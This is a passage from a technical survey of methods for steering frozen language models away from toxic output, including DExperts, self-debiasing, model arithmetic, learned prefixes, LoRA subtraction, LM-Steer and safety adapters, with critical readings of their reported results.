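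Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts, one from DExperts and one from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT or GeDi. Three people judged each of the 960 pairs and could call the two texts equal. They chose DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the other methods. Its margin over unsteered GPT-2 was 10 percentage points, and they rated the two equally fluent. This margin looks small beside the fall in toxicity probability because toxicity probability describes the worst of 25 continuations, while most randomly drawn pairs probably contained no toxic text.

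Generating a 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 seconds with small experts added, and 0.33 seconds with large ones. GeDi took 0.28 seconds and PPLM took 25 seconds.

### Fewer models, less data and less access

Clean comments are easy to collect, but an operator may want to run only one extra model. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the frozen model doubles as the expert. Replacing z⁺ with z gives

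new probabilities = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

This version still produced less toxicity than GeDi, but perplexity rose to 52 and the text became more repetitive, with Dist-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a weaker contrast. GPT-2 was trained on web pages and the anti-expert on comments, so subtracting the anti-expert's logits from GPT-2's also penalises a conversational style. The formula also sharpens the frozen model's distribution. Where the anti-expert gives tokens equal logits, α = 2 triples the differences between the frozen model's logits, which is the same as lowering the temperature to a third. In the example above, "kind" would fall from 0.09 to 0.06 even though the anti-expert doesn't favour it, because the frozen model already gave it a low probability.

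The training data can be very small. Three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU, with 40,960 tokens (roughly 650 comments) of each kind, produced experts that lowered toxicity to about GeDi's level. More data improved the result. A community with its own idea of what is offensive could label roughly 650 comments of each kind in a few days.

DExperts also needs little access to the frozen model. Liu and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3 Ada, a small version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned log probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, which they adjusted with experts built from GPT-2 Large before sampling. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293, and toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same as for GPT-2. OpenAI's reasoning models no longer return log probabilities, so outsiders can't repeat this on them.

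### Later tests of DExperts

The 2021 toxicity scores are hard to compare with recent ones. A results table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues lists DExperts at its original score of 0.314, but unsteered GPT-2 Large at 0.385 instead of the original experiment's 0.527. DExperts therefore seems to reduce toxicity by 18% against the new baseline, compared with 40% in its own experiment. In the same table, PPLM and DAPT appear more toxic than the unsteered model. The two baselines have almost identical perplexity, 25.5 and 25.6, so the lower score probably reflects a change in Perspective's scoring rather than in the model's text. The 40% reduction from the original experiment is the safer figure.

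*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes a small replication with GPT-2 Small and the original small experts. With one continuation per prompt, the share of toxic texts fell from 4.2% to zero. Only the steered runs used a repetition penalty, so steering may not explain the whole drop. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts built to elicit prejudice without slurs, 1.5% of the steered texts scored as toxic. The researchers interpreted this as a weakness against implicit hate, but they had no unsteered result for these prompts, and Perspective often misses hate without slurs.

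They also measured a tenfold slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so their software probably caused much of the remaining slowdown. They attribute the longer time for the ToxiGen texts, 3.2 seconds, to the method working harder on difficult prompts. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token, and the difference may come from length, since these texts could be 30 tokens long instead of 20.

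*UniDetox* reports that DExperts reduced toxicity in newer base models of about 7 billion parameters. DExperts did better than Task Arithmetic, which edits a model's weights, on LLaMA2-7B but worse on OPT-6.7B. For languages other than English, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies the shortage of good multilingual experts as the bottleneck for this kind of steering.

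### The model as its own anti-expert

A large model's training data contains plenty of abuse, so the model may be able to supply the contrast without further training. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) began by testing whether models recognise toxic text. They showed each model a passage, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Averaged over six attributes, GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time and the 11-billion-parameter T5 agreed 87.3% of the time, while GPT-2 Small did no better than chance. The test passages came from the two extremes of Perspective's scores, which made the task easier than judging borderline text.

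To steer a model, Schick and colleagues run it twice at each step. The first run reads the prompt as usual. The second reads the same prompt after a line such as "The following text contains a threat:", which encourages the unwanted behaviour. For each token w, they compute

Δ(w) = p(w | prompt) − p(w | prompt with the toxic instruction)

If Δ is zero or positive, the token keeps its original weight. If Δ is negative, the instruction has made the token more likely, and a decay function multiplies its probability by exp(λΔ), where λ is the control strength. Every token keeps some probability, so perplexity can still be computed, which would be impossible if the method banned tokens outright.

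Self-debiasing compares probabilities by subtraction, while DExperts divides them. Suppose the instruction raises a slur's probability tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001. Δ is only −0.0009, so even λ = 100 reduces the slur's weight by just 9%, whereas DExperts at α = 1 would divide it by ten. If the instruction raises the probability of the word "a" from 0.30 to 0.33, Δ is −0.03 and λ = 100 cuts its weight by 95%. Subtraction protects rare tokens from noisy estimates, but it can barely reduce the weight of a rare slur while suppressing a common word unrelated to toxicity.

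In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) kept the decay function but replaced the toxic instruction with a trained model. They ranked web documents by Perspective score and trained copies of GPT-2 Small on the most toxic 5% and the most toxic 2%. The table shows the share of continuations that scored as toxic on 1,225 challenging prompts, with λ = 100.

| Model being steered | Source of contrast | Toxic continuations |
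|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | None | 38.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | Toxic instruction (self-debiasing) | 31.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | Model trained on the most toxic 5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | Model trained on the most toxic 2% | 32.0% |
| GPT-2 Small retrained on the least toxic 5% | None | 11.2% |
| GPT-2 Small retrained on the least toxic 5% | Model trained on the most toxic 2% | 5.8% |

With the frozen model, the trained contrasts worked about as well as the instruction. Retraining GPT-2 on clean text produced the large reductions, and using the toxic model then roughly halved the remaining toxicity. Park and Rudzicz used Perspective both to choose the training documents and to score the output, which may overstate how well the retrained versions did. They did not report perplexity.

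### Language model arithmetic

All these methods add and subtract the predictions of several models. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, put them into one framework. An operator writes a formula such as M + M_formal − 0.5·M_angry, in which each term is a language model, or the same model with a different instruction. If term i has weight λᵢ and distribution Qᵢ, the combined distribution is

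P = softmax( Σᵢ λᵢ log Qᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ )

Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this P minimises the weighted sum Σᵢ λᵢ · KL(P ‖ Qᵢ), so it best balances staying close to the models with positive weights against moving away from those with negative weights. DExperts is M + αM⁺ − αM⁻. A classifier C can also be a term, and FUDGE is M + C.

Dividing by the total weight makes negative terms stronger than their written weights suggest. For example, an earlier method, PreAdd, uses M − 0.6·M_toxic, where M_toxic is the same model with an instruction to be toxic. The weights add up to 0.4, so dividing by their sum gives 2.5 log M − 1.5 log M_toxic. This is equivalent to DExperts with α = 1.5 and only an anti-expert, which is created with an instruction instead of training.

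Subtracting M_toxic also raises the probability of tokens that the toxic instruction makes less likely, whether or not they suit the text. Dekoninck and colleagues avoid this with a union operator, which takes the larger of two models' probabilities for each token. In the formula M − 0.96·union(M_toxic, M), any token that is at least as likely without the instruction keeps its original weight. The formula multiplies the weight of every other token by (M/M_toxic)²⁴. A token that the instruction makes 10% more likely keeps about a tenth of its weight, and one that it makes twice as likely keeps almost none.

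In the main test, each model replied to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan politics board. Toxicity here is the average Perspective score. Perplexity is computed with the unsteered model itself, so only perplexities in the same column are comparable.

| Formula | Llama-2-13b: toxicity | Llama-2-13b: perplexity | Pythia-12b: toxicity | Pythia-12b: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.288 | 13.5 | 0.264 | 22.9 |
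| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 | 15.5 | 0.230 | 27.7 |
| FUDGE: M + C | 0.234 | 14.7 | 0.212 | 24.4 |
| PreAdd: M − 0.6·M_toxic | 0.208 | 12.7 | 0.183 | 32.4 |
| M − 0.96·union(M_toxic, M) | 0.201 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 22.9 |
| The same + 0.04·C | 0.172 | 11.4 | 0.148 | 23.9 |

The union formula reduced toxicity slightly more than PreAdd on these two models, with lower perplexity. On a third model, MPT-7b, PreAdd's output was slightly less toxic. When GPT-4 compared replies from Llama-2-13b for toxicity and relevance, it chose the union formula's about as often as PreAdd's (40% and 38% of cases). Adding the classifier helped on all three models. Its weight of 0.04 is divided by a total weight of 0.04, so the classifier counts as fully as it does in FUDGE.

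Each language model in a formula normally adds one pass per token. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce the number of passes with speculative sampling. Part of the formula drafts several tokens, and the remaining models then check the whole draft in one pass, accepting or replacing tokens so that the output distribution exactly matches that of the full formula. With Llama-2-13b-Chat and four-term formulas, this cut passes per token from 4 to at most 1.44 and roughly halved the time. The saving shrinks as the control gets stronger because the remaining models reject more of the draft. These speed tests used milder settings than the toxicity tests.

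Another method adjusts the strength at every step. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracts an unwanted model's scores, suppresses too many useful tokens and can make text incoherent. Its method compares the frozen model with a small toxic model and sets the strength to ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)), where δ measures how far their predictions differ. The strength is 0 when the models agree, 0.41 at δ = 1, and always below 1.

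### Replacing the experts with word counts

SWAI, described by An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, needs no second model or instruction. It counts how often each token occurs in texts labelled toxic and in texts labelled non-toxic. A token's score is the logarithm of its odds in the target class minus the logarithm of its odds in the other class, divided by an estimate of the standard error:

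score = (log odds in target − log odds in other) / √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the token's counts in the two classes, slightly smoothed. If each class contains 100,000 tokens and we ignore the smoothing, a word with counts of 200 and 20 scores 9.8. A word with counts of 10 and 1 scores only 2.2, because the same tenfold difference is weaker evidence when the word is rare.

At each step, SWAI takes the frozen model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores for the target class. This makes each of them about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other 50. The factor is the same however toxic a token is, so an insult with a 90% probability would drop only to 67% even if all the alternatives got the boost.

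Unlike the tests above, the toxicity test measured whether the output matched a request for either toxic or non-toxic text. An and colleagues used base models from the Llama 3 family, with GPT-4o as the judge. SWAI matched the request 78.3% of the time, DExperts 76.9%, GeDi 52.6%, and a plain instruction 50.3%. Readers can calculate how three of the methods did on each kind of request from the published precision and recall, but the DExperts row appears to average the two classes, while the others report only the toxic one.

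| Method | Toxic text when asked for it | Non-toxic text when asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.5% | 100% |
| DExperts | 20% | 97% |
| SWAI | 38% | 99.5% |

The DExperts figures are consistent with a set of only 78 texts, and the SWAI figures with a set of 300. SWAI's lead comes largely from producing toxic text on request. When the target was non-toxic text, which is the goal of a safety control, the plain instruction never failed. The results also don't include an unsteered model, so they can't show how much SWAI reduces toxicity.

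An and colleagues showed that the scores matter, not just the boost. When they shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy fell by 25 to 46 points on politeness and reading level. They didn't run this check for toxicity.

### How much a trained expert adds

Park and Rudzicz's experiment comes closest to directly comparing the two, since it used the same decay function with a trained model and with an instruction. The better of the two trained models beat the instruction by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,225 prompts. GPT-2 Small can barely recognise toxicity when asked, so a larger model should produce a better contrast from an instruction alone. But a decay function that largely ignores rare tokens may waste much of what a trained model has learned about slurs.

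How a method combines the predictions seems to matter at least as much as the source of the contrast. Self-debiasing and PreAdd both use an instruction, but on Llama-2-13b PreAdd lowered toxicity more than twice as much. It also beat FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier. Training still helped, because the classifier reduced toxicity further when Dekoninck and colleagues combined it with the union formula.

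Trained experts still have some practical advantages over instructions. An instruction requires a second pass through the large model, while a GPT-2 Small expert needs little computation compared with a model of 13 billion parameters. An expert can also learn a community's standards from examples when those standards would be hard to describe in an instruction. An instruction-tuned model might refuse to imitate toxic text, which would weaken the contrast. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their toxicity tests on base models, so their results don't show whether this happens.

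Word counts are a poorer substitute because they ignore context. Liu and colleagues illustrate DExperts with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the toxic model favours "her" over "his". An expert pair can lower the probability of "her" after this prompt without changing it in "he thanked her". In SWAI's table, "her" has the sixth-highest toxicity score of any token, just below "stupid", and that score is the same in every sentence. None of these studies compared the toxicity of text generated with a trained expert, an instruction and a word table in the same formula at equal perplexity, so the benefit of taking context into account has not been measured.

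## Small trained modules attached to a frozen model

The expert and anti-expert in DExperts are complete language models, and each processes the whole text separately. A much smaller module can steer a frozen model if it reuses what that model has already computed. Researchers train the module on labelled text while the large model's weights stay fixed. Where the module attaches affects how much compute it needs and how an operator switches it off.

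| Module | What training adjusts | Where it attaches | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Extra keys and values | Start of the cache, in every layer | Leave it out of the cache |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | Two thin matrices per weight matrix | Inside the layers | Drop the added term |
| LM-Steer | One square matrix | Output embeddings | Set the strength to 0 |
| Side network | A small parallel network | Reads activations, corrects logits | Ignore its output |

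### Learned prefixes

PPLM computes a new edit to the cache for every token, whereas a prefix is learned once, during training, and then added to the cache. The prefix consists of keys and values placed before the prompt's own in every layer, and the model attends to them as if they came from earlier words. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers, so one prefix position, with a key and a value in each layer, takes 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. A prefix of 20 positions therefore has about 983,000 numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's 345 million parameters.

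The simplest way to train a prefix is to make non-toxic comments more likely. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, found that this works for sentiment and topic but less well for toxicity, where the model has to learn which words to avoid in a given context. They therefore trained a toxic and a non-toxic prefix together, with the loss

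L = ω₁ · L_LM + ω₂ · L_d, where L_d = −log [ p(x | y) / Σ p(x | y′) ]

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss for a text x with the prefix for its label y, and the sum covers both labels. If a toxic comment is equally probable with either prefix, L_d is 0.69. If the toxic prefix makes it nine times as probable as the non-toxic one does, L_d falls to 0.11. GeDi uses the same comparison to train a separate guide model, whereas this method uses it to train the prefixes given to the generating model. Generation therefore needs only one prefix and runs at close to GPT-2's normal speed.

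The toxicity test used 203 prompts with Perspective scores of 0.5 or below, taken from the challenging part of *RealToxicityPrompts*. The prefixes gave good control even when trained on only 24 examples per class. Putting "This is a non-toxic comment:" before the prompt did not work, which is unsurprising for a base model. Qian and colleagues also trained prefixes without labels. These lowered toxicity too, but the researchers had to inspect the output to find out which prefix was toxic.

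A prefix steers the model fairly gently. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) compared several methods on GPT-2 Medium. Contrastive prefixes scored 79% for matching the requested sentiment, plain prefixes 72%, and GeDi 97%, but GeDi's perplexity was 127, against 23 for contrastive prefixes. A prefix also has no built-in way to adjust its strength, since it is either in the cache or not. *Air-Decoding* (2023) adds one by using a pair of opposed prefixes in a decoding rule with an adjustable exponent, but this requires running the frozen model more than once per token.

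### Low-rank adapters that can be added or subtracted

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · AB

For a d × k matrix W₀, A is d × r and B is r × k, where the rank r is small and α sets the scale. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 131,072 entries, 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes using a rank-16 adapter with Gemma 3 12B to rewrite toxic sentences in many languages. The adapter added about 65 million parameters, 0.55% of the model.

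An operator can keep the correction separate and skip it when needed, or merge it into W₀ so that it adds no computation. When active, the adapter changes the activations of every later layer in both cases.

There are two ways to use LoRA against toxicity. One is to train the adapter on clean text and add it. The other is to train it on toxic text and subtract it, an idea that comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). That experiment fine-tuned all of GPT-2 Large's weights θ on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, giving θ_toxic, and then moved the original weights the opposite way:

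θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ)

The classifier Detoxify rated 0.8% of 1,000 texts from the edited model as toxic, about a sixth of the original model's share. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed close to the original model's. Training on clean comments instead led to higher toxicity and higher perplexity. Similarly, the non-toxic expert in DExperts achieved little on its own. Subtracting weights leaves a single model of normal size, whereas DExperts has to keep its anti-expert running.

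*Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023) applies subtraction to a LoRA adapter on a LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions. The adapter's correction is the product of two matrices, A and B. Reversing it means changing the sign of only one of them, since (−A)(−B) = AB. When asked to insult someone on the internet, the edited model declined.

Subtraction can also remove things the operator wants to keep. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments learns both insults and a short, informal style, and subtracting the whole change removes both. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction on Llama 2 7B could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers compared the toxic change with the changes in seven other fine-tuned models, whose training texts included physics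 books and Roman novels. They set aside what the toxic change had in common with the others and subtracted only the remainder, which lowered toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks. DExperts avoids the same problem by contrasting its anti-expert with an expert.

### LM-Steer: one matrix on the output embeddings

To compute a logit, a language model multiplies the final activation, c, by a vector e that represents the candidate token, and adds up the products. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, place one learned matrix W between the two:

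new logit = cᵀ(I + εW)e = cᵀe + ε · cᵀWe

The first term is the original logit. The control strength ε can be positive or negative, so the same matrix can push the model towards clean or toxic text.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, and the second tracks rudeness. Let c = (1, 1). "Stupid" has the embedding (1, 2) and "mistaken" has (1, 0.5), so their logits are 3 and 1.5, and "stupid" is 4.5 times as likely. Let W replace the first number with zero and reverse the sign of the second. At ε = 1, both logits become 1 and the words are equally likely. At ε = −1, the logits are 5 and 2, and "stupid" is 20 times as likely. In a context where c = (1, 0), the model's prediction doesn't depend on the second number, so W has no effect at any strength.

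Training looks for the W that maximises

Σ over non-toxic texts of log P(x; +ε₀W) + Σ over toxic texts of log P(x; −ε₀W)

where ε₀ = 0.001. The matrix must make clean comments more likely when added and toxic ones more likely when subtracted. Han and colleagues also train a second matrix that has the same sign for both classes, so that it absorbs the general difference between comments and the web pages GPT-2 learned from.

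For GPT-2 Large, the matrix W has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, about 1.6 million, or 0.2% of the model's parameter count. The software applies W once per token to the final activation instead of changing 50,000 embeddings. Generation took 1.24 times as long as without steering, compared with 1.98 times for DExperts.

Han and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, generating 25 continuations per prompt with ε = 5ε₀. The table compares LM-Steer with other modules and adjustments they trained themselves.

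| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.365 | 21.0% | 21.1 |
| Soft blacklist | 0.270 | 15.4% | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuned word embeddings | 0.289 | 9.5% | 20.4 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 8.9% | 28.3 |

The soft blacklist learns one adjustment to each token's logit and applies it in every context, like the word counts in SWAI. It achieved most of LM-Steer's reduction in toxicity. LM-Steer, which takes context into account, lowered the toxicity probability by another 6.5 percentage points but raised perplexity by ten. The comparison doesn't include a stronger blacklist, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from context and how much from steering harder.

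Han and colleagues also claim a clear lead over DExperts, but this claim is harder to accept. Their scores for DExperts and unsteered GPT-2 are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021, and Perspective had changed since then. Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, while Han and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, the model they were steering.

Comparisons within the LM-Steer experiments are safer. On a development set, raising the strength from ε₀ to 8ε₀ cut toxicity probability from 56.0% to 11.8%, while perplexity rose from 24.2 to 31.3. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that was not in the 2021 study, LM-Steer reduced toxicity probability from 22.9% to 12.4% without raising perplexity. Expected maximum toxicity on the development set was 0.370 at 5ε₀, well above the 0.249 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

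Four students compared 50 of LM-Steer's texts with texts from each of three alternatives. They judged LM-Steer less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 in 24.5% of comparisons (49) and more toxic in 19.0% (38), and called the rest ties. Han and colleagues describe LM-Steer as significantly less toxic, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Thirty labelled comments were enough for LM-Steer to bring expected maximum toxicity down to 0.322, though fluency improved with about 3,000. Researchers can also inspect what its matrix has learned by listing the words it affects most. Most are insults such as "idiot" and "loser", but one group includes "disabled", "gun" and "Republicans".

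### A trained block above the last layer

LM-Steer can only apply a linear change to the final activation. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, insert a complete transformer block between the frozen model's last layer and its output embeddings. Their system, ADLM, runs this block twice per token, once with a "non-toxic" label and once with a "toxic" one. This gives two sets of logits, o⁺ and o⁻, which ADLM combines as

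final logit = o⁺ + α · min(0, o⁺ − o⁻)

If a token's logit is higher under the toxic label than under the non-toxic label, ADLM lowers its non-toxic logit in proportion to the gap. It leaves the non-toxic logits of all other tokens unchanged. Unlike DExperts, ADLM does not further raise the logits of tokens that score higher under the non-toxic label.

Only the added block runs twice, so the overhead is modest. ADLM has 131 million parameters and generated 100 texts in 5.5 seconds, compared with 124 million parameters and 3.6 seconds for plain GPT-2. DExperts took 24 seconds. The table shows toxicity probability on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and perplexity on the toxic prompts only.

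| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 88% | 48% | 59 |
| GeDi | 17% | 23% | 201 |
| DExperts | 32% | 8% | 96 |
| ADLM | 12% | 4% | 160 |

Kwak and colleagues attribute most of ADLM's high perplexity to cases where it avoids a toxic reply to a toxic prompt by producing an incoherent continuation. The 45 people in their evaluation still rated its text more fluent than GeDi's and DExperts' and equally coherent.

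The comment data contained about nine times as much clean text as toxic text. When the researchers stopped correcting for this imbalance in training, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 4% to 31%. It was 14% when they updated all of GPT-2's weights instead of only the new components, so keeping the model frozen did not weaken the control in this case.

With DialoGPT, a model trained for conversation, ADLM cut the share of offensive replies from 64.2% to 6.8%. The share of replies that took no position on the other speaker's message rose from 38% to 60%. Taking no position is often safe, but it makes for poor conversation when the message is harmless. *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) points out that the right stance depends on the message, since "I agree" is fine in reply to praise for a restaurant but offensive in reply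 to a slur. An operator therefore can't choose the control in advance.

### Disentangled Safety Adapters

A control that depends on the message needs a detector, and running a separate classifier on every message can take a lot of compute. The Apple paper *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors built as adapters that reuse the frozen model's activations. Information flows only from the model to the adapter, so the model's activations don't change. A detector made by fine-tuning the model with LoRA would change them, so the whole model would have to run a second time.

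They compare three detector designs. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. The bottleneck network adds a small feedforward step beside every layer, which compresses the activations to 32 numbers. The ladder network is a small transformer that runs alongside the large one and takes in activations from each of its layers. Its vectors are a sixteenth as wide as the large model's.

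The table reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unsafe text above a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each range covers four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe responses | Errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | 0.92 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
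| Asking the frozen model itself | 0.85–0.98 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Linear probe | 0.96–0.98 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.62–0.83 |
| Bottleneck network | 0.96–0.98 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Ladder network | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Separate full-size model | 0.96–0.99 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.88–0.93 |

The linear probe detects hate speech nearly as well as a second full-size model, and the ladder network adds little. Its large advantage is in spotting factual errors in summaries, a task unrelated to toxicity. The hate speech test was also fairly easy because it used only texts that people had rated 1 or at least 4 on a five-point scale, which removed most borderline cases.

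All three detectors add less than 1% to the model's computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe adds almost nothing, the bottleneck network adds 0.18% and the ladder network adds 0.77%. A separate full-size detector adds 100%. In measured time, the ladder network made a forward pass about 5% slower, though Krishna and colleagues had not optimised their software for speed.

An adapter can also steer. It then produces logits of its own, z_DSA, which the system mixes with the frozen model's logits, z_b:

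new probabilities = softmax(λz_b + (1 − λ)z_DSA)

Setting λ = 1 turns off the control, and setting λ = 0 uses only the adapter's logits. Suppose the reply to a harmful request can start with only "Sure" or "Sorry". The frozen model gives these words logits of 3 and 1, and the adapter gives them 0 and 4. The probability of "Sorry" is then 0.12 at λ = 1, 0.73 at λ = 0.5 and 0.98 at λ = 0.

Writing good text was much harder for a small adapter than classifying it. Krishna and colleagues steered Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned model without explicit safety training, using adapters trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. The original ladder network followed instructions poorly. At its best setting, λ = 0.4, an improved version reduced the score on StrongREJECT, a test of how far a model assists with harmful requests, by only 45%. It also lowered Zephyr's score on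 MT-Bench, which grades answers to ordinary questions, by 9%.

Copying the frozen model's last two layers and training the copies with LoRA worked better. At λ = 0, this adapter cut the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score. It needs about 6% more computation.

### Acting only when a detector fires

The control causes these losses on ordinary questions because it is always on. Krishna and colleagues therefore let the ladder detector set λ to 1 when it classifies a prompt as safe, so that the frozen model answers alone, and to 0 when it classifies the prompt as unsafe, so that the adapter takes over.

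How well this works depends on how common risky prompts are. Suppose 1% of prompts are risky, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of harmless prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, it flags 95 of the 100 risky ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It therefore fires on 5.9% of prompts, and 84% of those are harmless. In general, if π is the share of risky prompts, s the share of them that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate,

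share of prompts flagged = πs + (1 − π)f

share of flagged prompts that are harmless = (1 − π)f / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Most interventions in the example are mistakes, but selective control is still far better for ordinary users than permanent control because it affects only 495 of the 9,900 harmless prompts instead of all of them. If the control makes answers 10% worse, the average loss on harmless prompts falls from 10% to 0.5%. However, five of the 100 risky prompts get no control. If the control prevents 93% of harm when it is on, the system prevents 0.95 × 0.93, or about 88%, of harm overall.

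Few real detectors are as good as the one in this example. If scores for safe and unsafe prompts both follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector needs an AUC of 0.99 to catch 95% of unsafe prompts while flagging 5% of safe ones. The ladder network's AUC for unsafe prompts was about 0.93. Under the same assumption, it would catch 67% of unsafe prompts while flagging 5% of safe ones. To catch 95%, it would have to flag a third of the safe ones.

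Zephyr's measured results were nevertheless good. MMLU tests the model on multiple-choice exam questions, and JailbreakBench reports the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model handled safely. Lower StrongREJECT scores indicate safer responses.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% |
| LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% |
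| Copied layers, when flagged | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Ladder adapter, when flagged | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% |

With the ladder adapter, conditional control was at least as safe as LoRA, and it kept 97% of the original MT-Bench score instead of 90%. The total extra computation was under 2%. The requests in the two safety tests are openly harmful, which probably explains why the detector seldom missed them.

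The ladder adapter's StrongREJECT score may overstate its safety. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers, and this adapter wrote poorly at λ = 0, where it works without the frozen model's logits. Some of the answers scored as safe could just be bad answers. The copied layers kept more of the model's writing ability but had a worse safety score.

The MMLU results give a rough estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate, since none of the questions involves a harmful request. The ladder adapter lowered the score by 2.5 percentage points. Assuming the flagged questions were of average difficulty, the detector must have flagged at least about 5% of all questions, even if the adapter got every flagged one wrong.

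Non-toxic prompts often lead to toxic continuations, and a detector that checks only the prompt would leave most of those uncontrolled. The detector would have to keep checking as the model generates text. Krishna and colleagues trained detectors for both prompts and responses, but used only the prompt detector to set λ. Researchers have also applied conditional control to steering vectors, using a detector's output to determine whether to shift the activations.

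### Combining modules and moving them between models

In principle, an operator could combine a module that reduces insults with one that reduces sexual content, or download a module and attach it to a newer model. Experiments so far provide only limited evidence that this works.

LM-Steer has the simplest rule for combining modules. The operator scales each matrix by its own strength and adds them, giving ε₁W₁ + ε₂W₂. Han and colleagues combined a toxicity module with a sentiment module. Both worked, but each also affected the other's attribute, since negative text tends to be more toxic. Combining LM-Steer with a LoRA adapter was worse than using LM-Steer alone, raising expected maximum toxicity from 0.238 to 0.258 and perplexity from 28 to 42. The two modules were trained separately for the same goal, and the LoRA adapter changes the activations that LM-Steer's matrix acts on.

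Side networks should interfere less because they don't change the activations. However, Krishna and colleagues combined at most two adapters, one of which was the detector, so they did not test two steering adapters together.

Moving a module to another model is difficult because it depends on that model's internal vectors. A prefix for GPT-2 Medium has keys and values for 24 layers of width 1,024, so it doesn't even fit GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of width 1,280. LM-Steer can be converted. If a matrix H maps the new model's embeddings e′ to the old model's, so that e = He′, and does the same for the final activations, then

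cᵀWe = c′ᵀ(HᵀWH)e′

and HᵀWH is the matrix for the new model. Han and colleagues estimated H from 4,000 tokens that the two vocabularies share. The mapping is only approximate, and the text became unstable at normal strength, so they cut ε to a tenth. A matrix converted from GPT-2 Large gave GPT-2 Medium an expected maximum toxicity of 0.308, compared with 0.215 for a matrix trained on GPT-2 Medium directly.

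Independent reuse also requires researchers to release their code and trained models. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only 10 of the systems had both available. The study tested 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, with the same prompts and several classifiers. Most did worse than their developers had reported. The study did not cover toxicity, but many of the same systems are used to control it.

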